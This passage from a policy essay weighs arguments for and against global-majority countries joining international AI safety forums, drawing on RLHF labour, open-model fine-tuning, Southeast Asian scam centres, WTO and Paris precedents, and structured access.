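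The second claim concerns the people who rate model outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better answers from several that a trained base model gives to each prompt. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer uses its predictions to adjust the first model. Abungu and colleagues cite Sama, an American company with staff in Kenya, Uganda and India that did labelling work for OpenAI and reportedly paid Kenyan workers about $13 to $16 a day. They suggest higher minimum wages, psychological support and higher taxes on the industry, partly because these measures would make highly capable AI more expensive to build.

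This is the weakest of the four claims. Abungu and colleagues conceded that rich companies might simply pay more, and that other methods might replace human feedback. Developers have since come to rely much more on feedback from AI models and on tasks that software can check, such as mathematics and code. The proposal could also backfire. Human feedback helps make models refuse dangerous requests, so a tax on it might lead a company to do less safety training instead of building a weaker model. Kenyan raters deserve better pay and counselling whatever the effect on AI development.

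The third claim is that people in these countries could adapt an openly released model into a dangerous one. Such fine-tuning costs far less than training a model from scratch, and some methods train only a small number of added parameters. Abungu and colleagues describe Vicuna, a chatbot that researchers made by training one of Meta's models on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4 rated its quality at 92 per cent of ChatGPT's. More careful tests of such imitations showed that they had mostly copied ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge, although a later model called Orca did better by learning from explanations as well as answers. The proposed remedy is a duty to assess the risks of the most advanced adapted models and report them to a government agency, which would have to approve the riskiest models before release.

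Open models are now far more capable than in 2023, and anyone can remove their safeguards, so the concern about them has grown. But it has little to do with the global majority in particular, since a group in Lagos or Leeds could adapt a Chinese model on rented servers. Because criminals would not file reports, a reporting duty would mostly affect honest start-ups.

Abungu and colleagues best support their fourth claim, that these countries can sway multilateral rules. One precedent concerns the WTO's patent agreement, which required all members to protect new medicines for at least 20 years. In June 2001, during the HIV epidemic, the African Group and 17 other developing countries submitted a paper asking the WTO to read the agreement in a way that protected public health. That November, ministers in Doha confirmed that governments could let a local company make a patented drug without the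 patent owner's consent, and could choose the grounds for doing so. A further decision in August 2003 allowed countries without enough drug factories to import drugs made this way.

The other main precedent is the Paris climate conference of 2015, where India insisted that rich countries should cut their emissions first. Under Article 4 of the Paris Agreement, developed countries should take the lead with economy-wide cuts, while developing countries are only encouraged to move in that direction. The principle behind this was already in the 1992 climate convention, so India was defending an earlier gain as much as winning a new one. American negotiators also changed the article on the last day, insisting on "should" instead of "shall".

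In the negotiations over climate and medicines, developing countries had something the others needed. A climate agreement that left out India's emissions would have achieved much less, and Indian and Brazilian factories could make the medicines. Few global-majority countries control anything that frontier AI developers cannot do without. These precedents therefore apply better to problems that many governments must solve together, such as tracing fraud across borders, than to rules on how American or Chinese companies train models.

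Abungu and colleagues also warn that these countries could use their influence to make the world less safe. If they come to see highly capable AI as essential to their development, they may support weaker international rules and offer developers cheap labour and loose data protection. India's agenda for the New Delhi summit gives this worry some support. Abungu and colleagues want to include these countries early and train their officials in the risks, because governments that have to fight to be included will distrust whatever the others propose.

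The argument gives rich countries a reason to open their forums, but it gives a country such as Zambia much less reason to attend, since Zambians would benefit from a safer world whether or not their officials took part.

### What people near the scam centres know

In *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2025) argue that testers cannot properly estimate some risks without regional knowledge. Their main example is the criminal networks that run online scams from Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. Many of the workers in the scam centres are trafficking victims. Americans alone lost an estimated $3.5 billion to these networks in 2023. In an early experiment they cite, AI agents completed scams from start to finish 36 per cent of the time.

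How much a new model would increase the losses depends on what limits the scammers. A safety institute might measure how persuasive the model's messages are, but extra persuasion matters only if persuasion is the limit. If the limit is how many conversations workers can hold at once or how many languages they can write, a mediocre model that handles hundreds of chats in German could increase losses a great deal. If the limit is moving stolen money through banks, even a brilliant model might add little. Investigators and former workers in the region are likely to know which limit applies, while a laboratory in London could easily guess wrong.

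The estimate also depends on the defenders, and Ee and Kraprayoon note that defenders in much of the region have fewer resources than those in North America and Europe. Singapore chaired a session at the Bletchley summit, but Thailand, which borders all three countries with scam centres, did not attend.

Kenya has similar knowledge about mobile money. Podar, Baffour and colleagues of the youth organisation Encode point out in *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide* that the payment service M-PESA lifted about 194,000 Kenyan households out of poverty but also exposed people to new kinds of fraud. That experience may be one reason Kenyan researchers wrote fraud tasks for the institute network.

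This argument is more persuasive as a case for including local experts than for giving their governments seats. A diplomat from Bangkok may know no more about scam compounds than one from Oslo, and an institute could hire a Thai investigator without inviting the Thai government to take part. But testers have to realise what knowledge they lack before they can hire someone who has it. Regularly including Southeast Asian researchers in planning tests would help testers notice those gaps.

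### Legitimacy

One of Podar and colleagues' two arguments about legitimacy is that fairness requires giving people a say in decisions that affect them, even if the result would be the same without them. This is hard to dispute, but it is a claim about people, and a government does not always speak for its people. For example, giving a seat to a ministry that uses AI to watch its critics would do little to give those critics a say.

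The other argument, made by Podar and colleagues, is that if rich countries write the rules alone, other governments will dismiss the rules as neo-colonial and comply less. They cite the UN's 2018 migration compact, which they say struggled because it lacked broad support. The example hardly fits, because every UN member could take part in those negotiations, yet governments including the United States and several in Europe pulled out.

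Their comparison with toxic waste is better. In the 1980s, companies in rich countries shipped hazardous waste to poorer countries with weaker environmental laws, until governments agreed on the Basel Convention to control the trade. An AI company might likewise try out a risky product in a country where nobody checks it. Rules against this would need the cooperation of the countries that receive the products, so it would be sensible to write the rules with them. But the AI forums have not yet adopted any binding rules, so the prediction about compliance is untested.

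### The fear of a token seat

A government that attends a summit may lend its approval to decisions that others have already made. Hosts value having many signatories. India delayed the New Delhi declaration to "maximise" their number, according to The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories*. Most of the 89 states that signed cannot name anything they changed.

Involving many governments can also make it less clear who is responsible. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) argues that safety needs broad cooperation, but that this must not reduce the accountability of the leading developers and the states with power over them. If 89 governments share responsibility for trustworthy AI, the two best able to bring it about may find it easier to do little.

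Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh set a higher standard for participation, which requires a substantive part in setting agendas, negotiating rules and writing standards. Signing a finished declaration would not meet it. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* sets much the same standard for including civil society groups and academics.

Tokenism is therefore a good reason to be choosy about declarations, but a weaker reason to refuse technical work, in which even a junior partner learns something. Before joining a test, a government could ask for a say in the categories of harm, direct access to the models, and the right to publish its disagreements. If the organisers refuse all three, it would lose little by staying out. A boycott would put pressure on them only if people would notice the country's absence, as they would with India or Brazil.

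### Officials with other work to do

Podar and colleagues list three reasons a country might miss a summit. The host may not have invited it, it may lack the staff to contribute, or the agenda may have little to do with its concerns. Others exclude the country only in the first case. For a government with few specialists and more urgent problems, staying away may be reasonable.

In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue that investing in safety helps emerging economies innovate and develop over the long term. They may well be right, since a hospital, for example, is more likely to keep using a chatbot that works. But their argument supports spending on safety at home, and does not show that this spending should include attending summits.

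If a ministry has three officials who understand AI, and one of them spends three months of the year preparing for meetings, travelling and writing reports, the forums take up a twelfth of the team's time. That is reasonable if she returns with a test the ministry can use on its own systems, but it is a lot of time to spend on a declaration. A ministry that has not yet checked the chatbots in its hospitals should probably do that first.

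Organisers could make taking part easier. Podar and colleagues suggest that they consult absent governments after each summit, asking them to comment on the outcome and suggest subjects for the next agenda. This would be less useful than helping to write the text, but officials could reply without travelling.

### Two countries and a few companies

Even rich states have little control over frontier AI. Third World Network cites an analysis by the think tank RAND, which found that American models received about 93 per cent of visits to the main language-model websites in August 2025 and Chinese models about 6 per cent. These figures understate the use of Chinese models because they exclude models that people download and run themselves. Fortune reports acute concern in Europe about depending on the United States and China. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the New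 Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

This objection is right that a vote in Geneva would not make an American company delay a frontier model. But France and Japan face the same limit and still attend, presumably to compare testing methods, learn what others have found and meet partners. Poorer countries can attend for the same reasons. Levy Daniel's argument is also about concepts and standards, which governments can influence without controlling what companies build.

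States also still control their own markets, as Chesterman points out, and Brazil's dispute with Meta showed what a state with a large market can achieve. Smaller countries would have to act together to have the same effect. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* considers how global-majority states could coordinate, because access to AI otherwise depends on the United States and China. But these states have coordinated poorly so far, as Latin America's split over the UN Panel showed.

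### Whether more members would slow the work

Working with a wide membership has been slow at the UN. Governments agreed to create the Panel in September 2024 and took 11 months to settle its terms. The Panel published its preliminary report in July 2026, 21 months after the original decision. By comparison, governments at Bletchley asked for the International AI Safety Report in November 2023, and an interim version appeared six months later.

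Such delays matter more for AI than for most subjects. At the pace of progress the Panel reported, the software tasks that leading systems can complete would have grown to between three and seven times their original length while diplomats negotiated the Panel's terms.

But that time was spent negotiating a mandate among 193 governments, which a joint test does not require. Small groups can also be slow, as the institute network was in settling its name. Adding a language to a test mostly means adding translators and reviewers, who can work at the same time as those for the other languages.

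*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) concludes that clubs of like-minded countries make decisions more easily but may find it harder to enlist other countries later. WAICO, a Chinese-led organisation, could be an early sign of this, since many states that the network never invited have now joined it. A reasonable compromise would be to let small teams run the tests and let a much larger group propose what they test. Proposals such as a Malawian midwife's list of phrases would not delay the testing.

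### Three remedies from *Voice and Access in AI*

*Voice and Access in AI*, a white paper from October 2024, proposes three ways to give global-majority countries more influence and more access to AI while meeting frontier states' security and commercial concerns. They are interest alignment, participatory architecture and safety assurance. Abungu and Adan contributed to the paper, and Adan has also worked on several of the other studies that favour wider participation, so the agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than if they came from separate groups.

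Interest alignment means finding arrangements that frontier states would want for their own reasons. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* distinguishes altruistic motives, such as supporting economic growth and self-determination in poorer countries, from geopolitical ones, such as winning cooperation on AI governance. The geopolitical motives are probably more reliable because they do not depend on a government's generosity.

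Recent American policy fits that expectation. Brookings reports plans for a Tech Corps within the Peace Corps and new channels to finance exports of American AI. An African government could get cheaper systems and people to help install them. But an exporter looking for customers has no obvious reason to give them a vote on how it tests its products. Interest alignment could therefore plausibly give these countries access to AI, but it is much less likely to give them a say in how AI is tested.

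Participatory architecture concerns who makes the decisions, and it is the most direct answer to the fear that global-majority countries will get only token seats. Tech Policy Press' *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration* proposes that the UN Dialogue set up a permanent group on catastrophic and frontier risks, with balanced membership from all regions. The group could commission independent technical assessments, and global-majority governments and researchers would help write the frameworks that define the risks.

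The power to commission assessments is the most valuable part of that design, because it would let members from poorer countries get answers to their own questions without owning a laboratory. Commissioning them would require a budget, and developers would have to give the assessors access to models. Since the Dialogue's future is uncertain, a version in the institute network would be easier to start. Its members could reserve part of each joint test for tasks proposed by countries outside the network.

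Safety assurance is meant to make wider access less dangerous. One form is structured access, in which people use a model through a controlled service while the developer keeps the model. The developer can check who the users are, record what they do and cut off anyone who misuses the model. A national cybersecurity team could use such a service to search its own software for flaws without receiving a copy of the model that someone might steal. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) also try to balance access with safety, and argue that AI governance lacks systematic ways to share the benefits.

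Assurance can reduce the risk that users create for a developer, but it does not protect them from a change of policy in the developer's country. Under the American order of June 2026, foreign users lost their access however careful they had been. For work that must not stop, a country would also need an openly released model it can run itself.

Developers could make structured access fairer with little effort by publishing the conditions for getting it. If a company listed the security measures it requires, a government could work towards them, and could complain if it met them and was still refused.

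The near-term steps in *Voice and Access in AI* are more modest: wider internet access, national data infrastructure, AI education and stronger regional bodies. The first three would be worth funding even if there were no international forums. Stronger regional bodies would do the most to increase a small country's influence, but building them requires cooperation from neighbouring governments.
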